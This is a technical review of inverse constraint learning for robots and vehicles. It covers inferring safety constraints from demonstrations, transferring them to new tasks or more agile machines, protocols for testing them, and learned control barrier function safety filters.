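The experiment used a maze with ten goals. The simulated robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. Trained on one task, the constraint network learned walls that weren't there, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum didn't work either. Training one network on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls, and the policies matched the demonstrators in reward and violations.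 *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) later adopted this multi-task method.

For new tasks, Kim and colleagues assume that old and new tasks are random draws from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average excess violation is then at most $\bar\epsilon T + 3\epsilon T$, and the average loss of reward is at most $2\epsilon T$, provided that

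$$K \ge O\!\left(\log\!\Big(\frac{|\mathcal{F}_c|}{\delta}\Big)\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{F}_c|$ is the number of constraints in the class. For a task of 100 steps and ε of 0.01, the last factor alone is 400 million. The maze needed only ten tasks, so the theorem is far too pessimistic about cases like this one, but it can't tell an operator how many tasks are enough. And a candidate whose purpose is to take on harder work than before will not face random draws from the old tasks.

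Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, deal with excessive caution differently. Their method scores each action by combining expected reward with estimated safety, and allows some potentially unsafe steps if they make high-reward behavior much more likely. That may suit a user who can tolerate some violations, but not one with a hard constraint.

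### When the constraint is identifiable

Kim and colleagues also worked out when demonstrations determine the constraint completely. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The total violation is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with one unknown weight for each state-action pair, so the constraint is a flat boundary in the space of these frequencies. Just as two points determine a line and three determine a plane, it takes as many points as there are state-action pairs to determine this boundary.

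There must therefore be as many distinct expert policies as state-action pairs, and none can be a mixture of the others. Each must be optimal for its task and limited by the constraint, so that the expert could get more reward without it. A policy that the constraint doesn't limit lies away from the boundary and can't help locate it. If all these conditions hold, only one constraint fits, apart from its scale.

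A robot that chooses among three speeds on 100 stretches of road has 300 state-action pairs, so its operator would need 300 different expert policies, each reaching the constraint's limit, to identify the constraint. The record of a single cautious policy provides at most one. Kim and colleagues conclude that identifiability is too strong a goal, since the constraint must be known only where a policy's reward might lead it. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead defines the learning target as the whole set of cost functions that could explain the expert's behavior. Even a well-determined constraint only approximates what Qadri and colleagues call the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure.

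### A safe set without known rewards

All these methods require knowing the demonstrator's reward, because they compare it with what he or she could have earned. But drivers on a public road have different destinations and preferences, which nobody has written down. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts unlabeled demonstrations into groups with similar preferences, then learns each group's preferences and the constraints that all the groups share. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that an operator can use a method called CoCoRL to obtain a safe set without learning the rewards.

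CoCoRL describes each policy by its feature expectations, $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$. A feature is a measurable aspect of behavior, such as whether a car is speeding, and its expectation is the total the policy would accumulate on average, with later steps counting for less. The method assumes that each unknown constraint $j$ limits some weighted sum of these totals, $\phi_j^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi) \le \xi_j$. Given $k$ safe demonstrated policies, it accepts any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs:

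$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = w_1\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + \dots + w_k\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_k).$$

The shares $w_1, \dots, w_k$ can't be negative and must add up to one. The policies that meet this condition form the convex hull of the demonstrations. For two features, one could draw it by stretching a rubber band around the demonstrated points. The proof that every policy in it is safe takes one line:

$$\phi_j^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_j^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi_i) \le \sum_i w_i\, \xi_j = \xi_j.$$

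Each demonstration stays within the limit, so an average of them does too. Suppose one driver speeds on 10% of steps and follows too closely on 2%, while another speeds on 4% and follows too closely on 8%. If both are acceptable, a policy that speeds on 7% and follows too closely on 5% must be as well. The proof doesn't require knowing the weights, the limits, or even the number of constraints. It assumes that the drivers were safe, but not that they were good at reaching their goals.

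Lindner and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger set as safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, one can draw a flat boundary that separates it from all the demonstrations. The data can't rule out that this boundary is the true constraint, because the demonstrators might have behaved the same way if it were.

A driver who never speeds and always keeps his distance can therefore fall outside the hull if every demonstrator sped a little and followed a little too closely. The method does not assume that less speeding is safer. An operator who does assume this, by requiring that no weight in $\phi_j$ is negative, can, without new demonstrations, safely add every policy that does no worse on any feature than some policy in the hull.

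If the demonstrators are somewhat diverse and each acts optimally for their own reward, the operator can also identify policies that are certainly unsafe. These are policies that would have served a demonstrator better under any reward that explains that demonstrator's behavior, so the courtyard inference works even when the reward is unknown. New demonstrations would be most informative about policies that are neither certainly safe nor certainly unsafe.

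The guarantee applies to policies, and an operator sees only a finite number of trips from each. Lindner and colleagues show that violations exceed the limits by at most ε, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if there are more than

$$\frac{d \log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

trips per demonstrator, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of constraints, and γ the discount on later steps. With four features, four constraints, 200 demonstrators, γ of 0.9 and δ of 5%, keeping the excess within 1% of the largest possible total takes about 19,400 trips from each demonstrator. A stricter version keeps only the policies that would be in the hull for every plausible value of the estimates, but with little data that set can be empty.

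### Tests in grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL in ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and four constraints on how often an agent could visit ten other cells. They tested the learned constraints on the original tasks, on new goals, and in a version of the grid where moves no longer failed at random. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and with more demonstrations their reward approached the highest that any safe policy could earn.

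None of the alternatives based on inverse reinforcement learning, which explains behavior by a reward alone, learned safe policies. Lindner and colleagues give a theoretical reason. If a rule allows speeding on at most 20% of steps, the best policy may have to speed some of the time. But a problem with only a reward always has an optimal policy that always makes the same choice in a given state, and such a policy may speed whenever it can.

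The driving experiment used a simulated four-way intersection. The constraints allowed speeding on at most 20% of steps, driving too close to another car on 20%, leaving the road on 10% and collisions on 5%. A policy could therefore crash and still count as safe. In one test, every demonstrator turned left or right, and the new policy had to go straight. In another, the surrounding drivers were defensive in the demonstrations and aggressive in the evaluation.

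CoCoRL stayed within the limits in both tests, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the hull was small, and the optimizer sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then used a default controller that stopped before the intersection and stayed there, which is safe but earns nothing. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning earned decent rewards and mostly avoided crashes, but ignored speed limits and following distances when these conflicted with the reward.

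Lindner and colleagues also compared CoCoRL with an idealized form of imitation, which reuses whichever demonstrated policy earns the most reward on the new task. Imitation outperformed CoCoRL on the original tasks because it involved no optimization that could fail. But it couldn't go straight, since no demonstrator had, and it became unsafe among aggressive drivers because the same actions can have different consequences in new traffic. CoCoRL instead searches for new actions that keep the feature totals within the demonstrated range.

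### Does the hull only replay old behavior?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but object that it forces the learner "to simply replay previous expert behavior". They argue that it can't meaningfully generalize and might do very badly on a new task. But a CoCoRL learner that had seen only turns was able to go straight, which looks like a clear counterexample.

The choice of features explains much of that success. The simulator recorded nine, including whether the car had turned left, turned right or gone straight. To infer the constraints, Lindner and colleagues used only the four for speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road. If they had included the direction of travel, every demonstration would have had a value of zero for going straight. Every average of the demonstrations would have too, so the policy that went straight would have been outside the hull.

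The grid experiments support the objection more directly. Their features were the frequencies of every action in every cell, so nobody had decided in advance what was irrelevant to safety. CoCoRL performed exactly as well as the method that reused demonstrated policies, both on the original tasks and on new goals.

Kim and colleagues' claim therefore holds for a hull built from everything the demonstrators did, but not for one built from a few well-chosen features. The second hull generalizes because of how a person chose those features. If the constraint depends on a feature that person left out, such as whether the road is wet, the one-line proof no longer applies, and a policy inside the hull can be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues list the need for a feature representation as a main limitation.

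Kim and colleagues' method can in principle go further from the demonstrations, but it requires a known reward and a class of constraints that contains the true one. An operator who can name every feature that matters for safety but doesn't know what the demonstrators wanted should prefer CoCoRL. An operator who knows the reward and has a good simulator can try Kim and colleagues' method, but will be less certain about what the result permits.

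### Synthetic violations from a learned model

Another drawback of the game is that its policies learn what is forbidden by doing it. That is harmless in a simulator, but an operator may have only a log of safe behavior. Some methods that work from fixed data, such as ICSDICE, need a second dataset from policies that may have broken the rules. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates the violations artificially. Its method, counterfactual KKT, is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints.

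The method starts by training a neural network on the safe log to predict the next state from the current state and action. This dynamics model stands in for a simulator. The method then takes a stretch of 24 demonstrated steps and makes 64 randomly altered versions of its actions. It runs each version through the model and computes a score:

$$\hat J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, r(x_h, u_h) + \gamma^H\, \hat V(x_H),$$

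where $x_h$ and $u_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come from the final state. Without $\hat V$, an altered version could score well by grabbing a quick reward and ending up somewhere hopeless. The method runs the demonstrator's own actions through the same model and keeps only the altered versions that score higher. These become its examples of forbidden behavior.

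Zhang and colleagues proved that this inference is valid under ideal conditions. Suppose the demonstrator earned the highest total reward the rules allowed, and the model and the estimate of later rewards are exact. If an altered version scored higher without breaking a rule, the demonstrator could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and earned a higher total. That contradicts the first assumption, so the altered version must have broken a rule at some step.

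The KKT conditions supply a second kind of evidence, from the demonstrations themselves. Where a small change in the demonstrator's actions would have increased the reward, a constraint must have been in the way. Formally, each step has a multiplier $\lambda_t \ge 0$ that measures how strongly the constraint holds the demonstrator back, and it can be positive only where the constraint is exactly at its limit:

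$$c(x_t,u_t) \le 0, \qquad \lambda_t\, c(x_t,u_t) = 0.$$

The constraint network learns from both kinds of evidence. In four simulated mazes, the predicted and true unsafe regions overlapped across an average of 0.71 of their combined area, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues also tested five simulated walking and running robots, over ten random seeds. They used each method's learned constraint to remove apparently unsafe data, then trained a policy on the rest.

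| Robot and limited quantity | Violating steps per 1,000, ICSDICE | Violating steps per 1,000, counterfactual KKT | Synthetic examples with a real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 100% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 100% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 92% |
| Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 95% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 100% |

These are large improvements, although the cheetah's is uncertain because its results varied so much between seeds. The walker still broke its speed limit on more than 7% of steps. The constraint learner used only safe data, but the final policies trained on a dataset that included unsafe behavior and was filtered using the learned constraint. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a policy would do if an operator had only the safe log.

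Zhang and colleagues again found excessive caution when they removed one kind of evidence at a time. With only the synthetic examples, the learned constraint rejected every transition in the test data for all five robots. With only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive on four of the five. Combining them gave a far more accurate boundary, but on every robot it still rejected more than the true constraint did.

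The method depends on its dynamics model being accurate for behavior that isn't in the log. The model learns from safe transitions but must predict the results of large random changes to the actions. If it overestimates the reward of an untried action, the method may forbid something harmless. If it underestimates the reward of a dangerous shortcut, the method never generates the example that would have revealed the danger. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest accounting for the model's uncertainty in future work. They give a sensitivity bound for a simpler version, in which the form of the constraint is known and only a number is missing. When errors in the model's parameters are small, the error in the recovered number is at most roughly proportional to them. From a single demonstration, that version recovered the cheetah's position limit as −2.98, close to the true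 value of −3. For an ant with the same limit, it recovered −2.05.

The method also needs the reward and its slope, meaning how the reward changes with small changes in behavior. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward with a learned approximation, violations by the ant with limited joint speeds rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per 1,000 steps. Training the approximation to match the true reward's slope as well as its value reduced violations to 67.0, but an operator who has to learn the reward doesn't know its true slope.

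## Testing an inferred constraint on a new task or a more able agent

Suppose several drivers take the same car along a narrow forest track blocked by a fallen tree. The car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow by at most 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. A careful driver is therefore never 30 metres from the tree at that speed. Someone who infers a constraint from these trips will conclude that this combination of speed and distance is forbidden, which is correct for this car. But a car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second stops within 25 metres, so the same combination is safe for that car.

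Qadri and colleagues showed that this problem is general. The failure set contains the states in which the car has hit the tree. Its backward reachable tube also contains every state from which the car can no longer avoid the tree. Inverse constraint learning recovers the tube, even with a perfect solver. The tube depends on the car's brakes and steering and on the road surface, while the tree is in the same place for every car. An operator who wants to apply the constraint to a more able candidate has to find out how much of it comes from the old car rather than the tree.

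### Why demonstrations reveal the tube

The argument starts with a lemma. Suppose two drivers have identical cars and goals, but one is ordered never to hit the tree and the other is ordered never to enter the tube. Their best policies are the same. The first driver must also stay out of the tube, because entering it would lead to a collision. The second driver can't hit the tree, because it is inside the tube. Both drivers therefore produce the same demonstrations, and no amount of such data can reveal which order a driver had.

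The theorem applies this to the first round of the game between a policy and a constraint. The policy player has no constraint yet, and its objective also rewards randomness, so it visits every state with some probability, including collisions. The constraint player looks for the function that best separates those states from the demonstrator's:

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

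Here ρ measures how often each of them visits state $s$. The demonstrator's frequency is zero inside the tube, so the value there is infinite. Qadri and colleagues assume that both frequencies are positive everywhere else, which makes the value finite, so the tube is exactly the set of states with an infinite value.

The proof assumes that a car inside the tube will crash. But the tube is defined for the worst possible gust or skid, and actual conditions are usually milder, so a driver could enter the outer part of the tube and get out again. A constraint learned from that driver would be smaller than the tube.

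Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car with a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car moved forward at 0.6 by default. The controls could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction in an agile version and by up to 0.7 in a less agile one, with the same limits on the turning rate. A disturbance could push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis. If the car faces the obstacle and the disturbance pushes it toward the obstacle at 0.6, the agile version can still back away at 0.3. The less agile version keeps moving forward at 0.5 even in full reverse, so it has to turn in time to avoid the obstacle.

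The researchers collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and learned a separate constraint for each version. They computed the true tubes with a numerical solver. The less agile car had the larger tube, and each learned constraint resembled its own car's tube. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to regions that the demonstrations hardly covered. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. According to Qadri and colleagues, this is why the method seemed to recover the true constraint in earlier work, which often used agile robots.

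### More and less agile machines

The agile car becomes too cautious if it is given the less agile car's constraint. In the forest example, it would have to stay 40 metres from the tree at 20 metres per second, although 25 metres would be enough. If the shortcut it was built to use requires coming closer than 40 metres, the constraint removes the benefit of its better brakes. The constraint may even rule out every policy that can do the task.

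In the other direction, a fully agile machine's tube is practically the failure set. By the lemma, a less agile machine ends up with the same policies whether it avoids the failure set or its own tube, so Qadri and colleagues expect the agile machine's constraint to transfer well to it. That holds if the operator trains the new policy with the less agile machine's dynamics, so that the policy learns to brake early. A check that only blocks a step into a forbidden state would act too late, because the constraint contains no braking distance.

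Qadri and colleagues also conclude that a constraint passed from a moderately agile machine to a less agile one would be too strict. This doesn't follow if the less agile machine can do nothing that the other can't, as when its control limit is 0.7 and the other's is 1.5. If the more agile machine can't avoid crashing from some state, neither can the less agile one, so the less agile one loses nothing by staying out of that state. In the forest example, the car with weaker brakes must start braking 40 metres from the tree to avoid hitting it, so respecting the stronger car's 25-metre limit, and the corresponding shorter limits at lower speeds, doesn't make it brake any earlier.

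If the candidate can do everything the demonstrator could and more, a perfectly learned constraint can be wrong only by being too strict. That reduces performance somewhat but doesn't cause collisions. However, many upgrades also bring the machine into states the demonstrator never reached.

### How a learned constraint becomes too permissive

The theorem requires the demonstrator to visit every safe state. Qadri and colleagues rely on randomness in the demonstrator's policy for this, but acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. Demonstrations from many tasks help, as they did in Kim and colleagues' maze.

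When the assumption fails, the type of error depends on where the learner went. If the learner visited a safe state and the demonstrator didn't, the formula marks the state as forbidden. If neither visited it, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the data are consistent with either forbidding or allowing the state. A neural network still outputs a number for that state, which depends on how the network generalizes from other states.

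Suppose the new car has the old brakes but a top speed of 30 metres per second. It needs 90 metres to stop from that speed. The old car never went faster than 20 in the demonstrations or in the simulator that trained the learner, so the network has no data on higher speeds. If the network extends the 40-metre limit to those speeds, it will allow the new car to be 60 metres from the tree at full speed. Even with the brakes fully on, the car will then hit the tree at about 17 metres per second.

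A new reward can have the same effect even if the car stays the same. If the old task gave neither the demonstrator nor the learner a reason to enter a side road, the data contain nothing about that road, and a candidate that makes deliveries there would rely on a guess.

### Experiments with new robots and tasks

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports one of the more successful transfers. The researchers inferred the constraint from the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving away from its starting point but could not go below −3 on one axis. They then applied it to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a Point robot that earned reward for moving in a circle. Over five random seeds, both robots matched the reward of an expert that knew the constraint.

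Two simpler methods never violated the constraint on the new robots, but they forbade too much and got less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint and had its runs cut short for violations. One of the two, an adaptation of an imitation method, had matched the successful method on the original task, so testing only on that task would not have revealed the difference.

This transfer was fairly easy, since a fixed line on the ground depends little on how a robot moves. The researchers also relearned the constraint for the Point robot using only the Ant's position, because the rest of the Ant's state had no counterpart in the Point robot. People had supplied part of the answer by choosing the features, as they had for the driving constraints that Lindner and colleagues transferred to new routes and traffic.

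The same method did worse when the dynamics changed in a way that mattered. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023), a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The 32 demonstrations used a bar, and the tests added objects that moved differently. Three older methods, including the one from the Ant experiment, worked with familiar starts and goals, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects.

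Jang and colleagues found that the older methods' constraints still contained parts of the original task. Their method, TCL, infers a total reward from the demonstrations, finds the task reward that alone best explains the behavior, and treats the rest of the total reward as the constraint. In a separate reaching task, TCL's constraint had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints were strongly correlated with it. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1% of the tray tests, and its largest lead over the next best method was 72%. But it requires someone to specify which features the task reward may use.

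### When the same rule is too strict and too lenient

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) varied the task and the robot separately in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. Their method draws boxes around the demonstrated values of features such as speed and distance to a hazard, and forbids everything outside the boxes. A Point robot and a Car robot each had two tasks, reaching a goal and pushing a box to a goal. The true constraint was always to stay out of hazards. In the table, cost measures violations of the true constraint. The numbers in parentheses are results for a constraint learned from the target robot doing the target task.

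| Constraint learned from | Applied to | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | Point, Push | 0.6 (0.6) | 54.5 (26.2) |
| Car, Goal | Car, Push | 0.7 (0.5) | 48.7 (24.6) |
| Point, Push | Point, Goal | 0.5 (13.9) | 4.5 (27.9) |
| Car, Push | Car, Goal | 0.3 (15.1) | 14.4 (33.7) |
| Car, Goal | Point, Goal | 12.2 (13.9) | 41.0 (27.9) |
| Point, Goal | Car, Goal | 4.9 (15.1) | 35.1 (33.7) |

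Constraints from the Goal task were too lenient for Push and roughly doubled the cost. When constraints from Push were applied to Goal, they were too strict. They reduced the Point robot's cost by 84% but also removed nearly all of its reward, so the cost was low mostly because the robot achieved very little. A likely reason is that even the Push demonstrators, who were trained with the true constraint, earned little reward, so boxes drawn around their behavior allow little else.

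Baert and colleagues got their best transfers between robots doing the same task, but these were far from perfect. With the Car's constraint, the Point robot kept 88% of its reward, but its cost was 47% higher. When the Car used the Point's constraint, its cost hardly changed but its reward fell by two-thirds.

The learned rules are readable, which helps explain these results. For the Point robot's Goal task, they include limits on speed and acceleration, although the true constraint concerned only hazards. A faster candidate would break them without doing anything unsafe. In one direction, the rule on nearby hazards applies only to sensor readings above 1.0, the top of the scale, so it can hardly ever apply. Rules learned from drivers on German highways forbid forward speeds below 20.67 (about 74 km/h if the unit is metres per second), so a car that obeyed them could not slow down for a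 traffic jam.

### Rules about order

Some constraints concern the order of events, such as a robot having to stay away from blue areas until it reaches a green one. A constraint on single states can't express this, because the same blue area is forbidden before the robot reaches green and allowed afterwards. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) searches for formulas with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It combines and mutates candidate formulas, keeps those that all demonstrations satisfy and that earlier policies violate, and trains a new policy on the result.

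In one navigation task, the true rule was that the agent must always stay more than 0.2 from red areas, and more than 0.25 from blue areas until it came within 0.08 of a green one. ILCL learned an almost identical formula, with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. The researchers then tested the learned constraints in larger workspaces, on new surfaces, and on holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, although the training holes were tilted by at most 10 degrees.

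All but one of the competing methods violated the true rule in more than 85.9% of episodes, and the exception often got stuck at the start. The competing methods included the multi-task game, which had done well in a maze with fixed walls. ILCL had the fewest violations in every task, but still broke the rule in 63.3% of episodes when it had to insert a peg into a tilted hole.

Cho and colleagues point out that one bad step makes a whole episode count as a violation. They also blame their training procedure, which lets a policy break the learned constraint if the reward is high enough. To separate errors in the constraint from failures to obey it, they took one example formula per task and looked only at runs that satisfied it. In the peg task, 11.2% of these runs broke the true rule, and the average over the four tasks was 7.8%. Many of the violations in the peg task therefore seem to come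 from policies that disobeyed a fairly accurate constraint. On a real robot arm, the constraint also worked for holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees, but each new hole required four hours of further policy training.

### Demonstrations under varied dynamics

Qadri and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a way to recover the failure set itself. An operator would collect demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. These shared states should approximate the failure set.

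The benefit of combining constraints would depend on which machines they came from. The tube of the car that stops in 25 metres lies entirely inside the tube of the one that needs 40, so combining the two gives the same result as using the better car alone. Adding a car that brakes badly but steers well could help, because it can escape from some states that the others can't. But if one learned constraint wrongly permits a state, the combined constraint permits it too, even if all the others forbid it.

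Recent evidence for varied dynamics concerns rewards, not constraints. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to choose the dynamics in which an expert demonstrates. Earlier work had shown that one set of dynamics leaves the expert's reward ambiguous, while two sufficiently different ones can resolve the ambiguity. Their method first cycles through the available dynamics, then repeatedly picks the one likely to reveal most about what is still uncertain. For any new dynamics $P$, the reward that a policy loses because of errors in the learned reward is

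$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right)+\mathcal O\!\left(g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, where $n$ is the number of rounds and $m$ is the number of demonstrations in each. $d_U$ is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the available dynamics can reveal, $d_\star$ also accounts for noise in the demonstrations, and $B_\theta$ limits the size of the reward's parameters. The second term depends on $g_\perp(P)$, which measures how strongly good behavior under $P$ depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal. More demonstrations under the same dynamics can't reduce the second term.

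In one experiment, Villin and colleagues used 100 demonstrations and ten sets of dynamics that differed from one another by uneven amounts, then tested the learned rewards on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, was 24.36 with a single set of dynamics, 19.59 when they cycled through all ten, and 12.63 when the method actively chose which set to use from the start. When the ten sets differed more evenly, cycling did almost as well as active choice (3.15 against 2.86), while a single set still gave 18.18. In another experiment, with 100 small mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match cycling with 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal, because an expert who moves in all directions about equally often shows that the reachable places are equally valuable.

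These were small problems with rewards of a known, linear form. The theorem limits the loss of reward but does not limit collisions. It does give reason to expect that some errors will remain no matter how many demonstrations come from similar machines.

### A test protocol

An operator who wants to know why a constraint fails should change one thing at a time. For the delivery robot, that could mean four tests:

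1. Repeat the original task with the original robot to get a baseline.
2. Change only the reward, for example with new addresses or tighter deadlines.
3. Change only the dynamics of the surroundings, for example with wet roads or heavier parcels.
4. Change only the agent, for example with better brakes, a higher top speed or different sensors.

The operator should then test the combination the candidate will face, because a higher speed and a wet road can each be safe alone but dangerous together.

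Each test should count both the unsafe states that the constraint permits and the safe states that it forbids. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert*, Peng and Billard (2024) taught a simulated robot arm to avoid obstacles, using two ways of training the policy. The policies broke the true constraint on only 0.47% and 0.15% of steps, and the learned constraints covered 94.2% and 99.9% of the truly unsafe region. But only 47.6% and 42.1% of what they forbade was unsafe. Counting only violations would have missed that more than half of the forbidden region was safe. The user must choose how far a state has to be from the demonstrations to count as unsafe, and this threshold shifts the balance between the two kinds of error.

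To make these counts, the operator must know the true constraint, as in a simulator with a planted rule that resembles the unknown one. The candidate's own tube is the correct standard for which states are safe or unsafe. If the operator used the failure set instead, a constraint that correctly kept a slow robot far from a wall would seem too strict. Counting errors along the candidate's own routes also helps, because an average over the whole space can hide a mistake at a corner that the candidate passes on every trip.

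The operator also has to separate errors in the constraint from errors in the policy, as Cho and colleagues did:

| What the candidate does in the test | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Obeys the learned constraint but breaks the true one | The constraint is too permissive |
| Obeys both but earns much less than a policy trained with the true constraint | The constraint is too strict |
| Breaks both | The policy training failed to enforce the constraint |
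| Breaks only the learned constraint | The constraint is too strict there, and the training didn't enforce it |

Finally, the operator should list the states that neither the demonstrator nor the learner visited and check whether the candidate's routes pass through any of them. The learned constraint is a guess about those states, so the operator should treat them as untested even if the constraint permits them.

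## Building a learned safe region and filtering actions

A safety filter can enforce a tested constraint while the candidate runs. It checks each action the candidate proposes, then allows, adjusts or replaces it depending on how close the machine is to the edge of a safe region.

### The barrier condition

A function $B$ defines the region by giving each state a score, which is zero or more inside the region and negative outside. Suppose the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x)+g(x)u$ when the machine applies the control $u$. Then $B$ is a control barrier function if every state has at least one available control that satisfies

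$$\nabla B(x)\,(f(x)+g(x)u)+\gamma(B(x))\ge 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which the score changes. Since $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$, the score may fall quickly while it is high but may not fall at all once it reaches zero. A machine that starts inside the region and always satisfies the condition therefore never leaves it. The filter picks the permitted control closest to the candidate's, in the form given by Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*:

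$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(x)=\arg\min_u \lVert u-\pi_1(x)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to the barrier condition.}$$

Suppose a robot can move in any direction and stop instantly, and is near a round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. Let the score $B$ be the distance to the obstacle's edge, and let $\gamma(B)=B$. When the robot is half a metre due west of the obstacle, it may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the candidate proposes moving east at 0.8 metres per second and north at 0.6, the filter cuts the eastward speed to 0.5 and leaves the northward speed unchanged. If the candidate kept heading for the obstacle's centre, the filter would slow the robot almost to a standstill in front of it, so the robot would be safe but wouldn't deliver the parcel.

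Distance works as a score here only because the robot can stop instantly. For the car in the forest, which can slow by 5 metres per second every second, a suitable score is the distance to the tree minus the stopping distance, or $d-v^2/10$. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the tree, has a score of −10. The score stays constant under full braking, so a car with a score of zero or more always has at least that one permitted control.

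Filters that work from camera images often use a world model, a network that compresses each image into an internal state $z$ and predicts the next one, $z'$. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, score these states with a value function based on

$$V(z)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is negative in a failure. $V$ is the worst margin that the machine will reach even with the best possible actions, so a negative value means it can no longer avoid failure. If the candidate's action would lead to a value near or below zero, the filter hands control to a fallback, a policy trained to keep the value high.

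### Learning the score without recorded failures

For complicated machines, researchers train a neural network to produce the score. They typically minimize a sum of three penalties:

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}[\varepsilon-B(x)]_+ +\sum_{\text{unsafe}}[\varepsilon+B(x)]_+ +\sum_{\text{safe actions}}[\varepsilon-\nabla B(x)(f(x)+g(x)u)-\gamma(B(x))]_+$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and ε is a small margin. The penalties push the score above zero at safe states and below zero at unsafe ones, and make recorded safe actions satisfy the barrier condition. But a cautious record may contain no unsafe states. Even if it contains some failures, the labels should mark as unsafe every state from which the machine can't stay safe. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that earlier methods assumed such labels were available, although they are hard to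 obtain.

Some methods therefore treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. ROCBF labels the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe. iDBF trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, finds actions that this policy would rarely take, and labels the states they lead to as unsafe. When demonstrations lie close together, those states overlap with safe ones and the labels contradict each other. In Tabbara and Sibai's test on a flat map with one obstacle, an iDBF filter reduced an imitation policy's success rate from 96.2% to 9.6%.

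In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026), Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues train a barrier function by labeling all the demonstrator's states as safe and all the learner's states as unsafe. They combined the barrier with two learning methods, trained both versions in simulation, and ran each 20 times on a real robot. Neither version collided, but one reached the goal once and the other 13 times. Without the barrier, the two methods collided in 10 and 6 runs and never reached the goal. The researchers warn that their barriers can reject safe behavior that the demonstrations rarely show.

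*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* infers a constraint using a version of Kim and colleagues' game between a policy and a constraint. It simulates a controller that heads for the goal without regard for safety, and uses the inferred constraint to label the states the controller visits. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision, followed by the percentage that reached the goal.

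| Simulated machine | ROCBF | Labels from inferred constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

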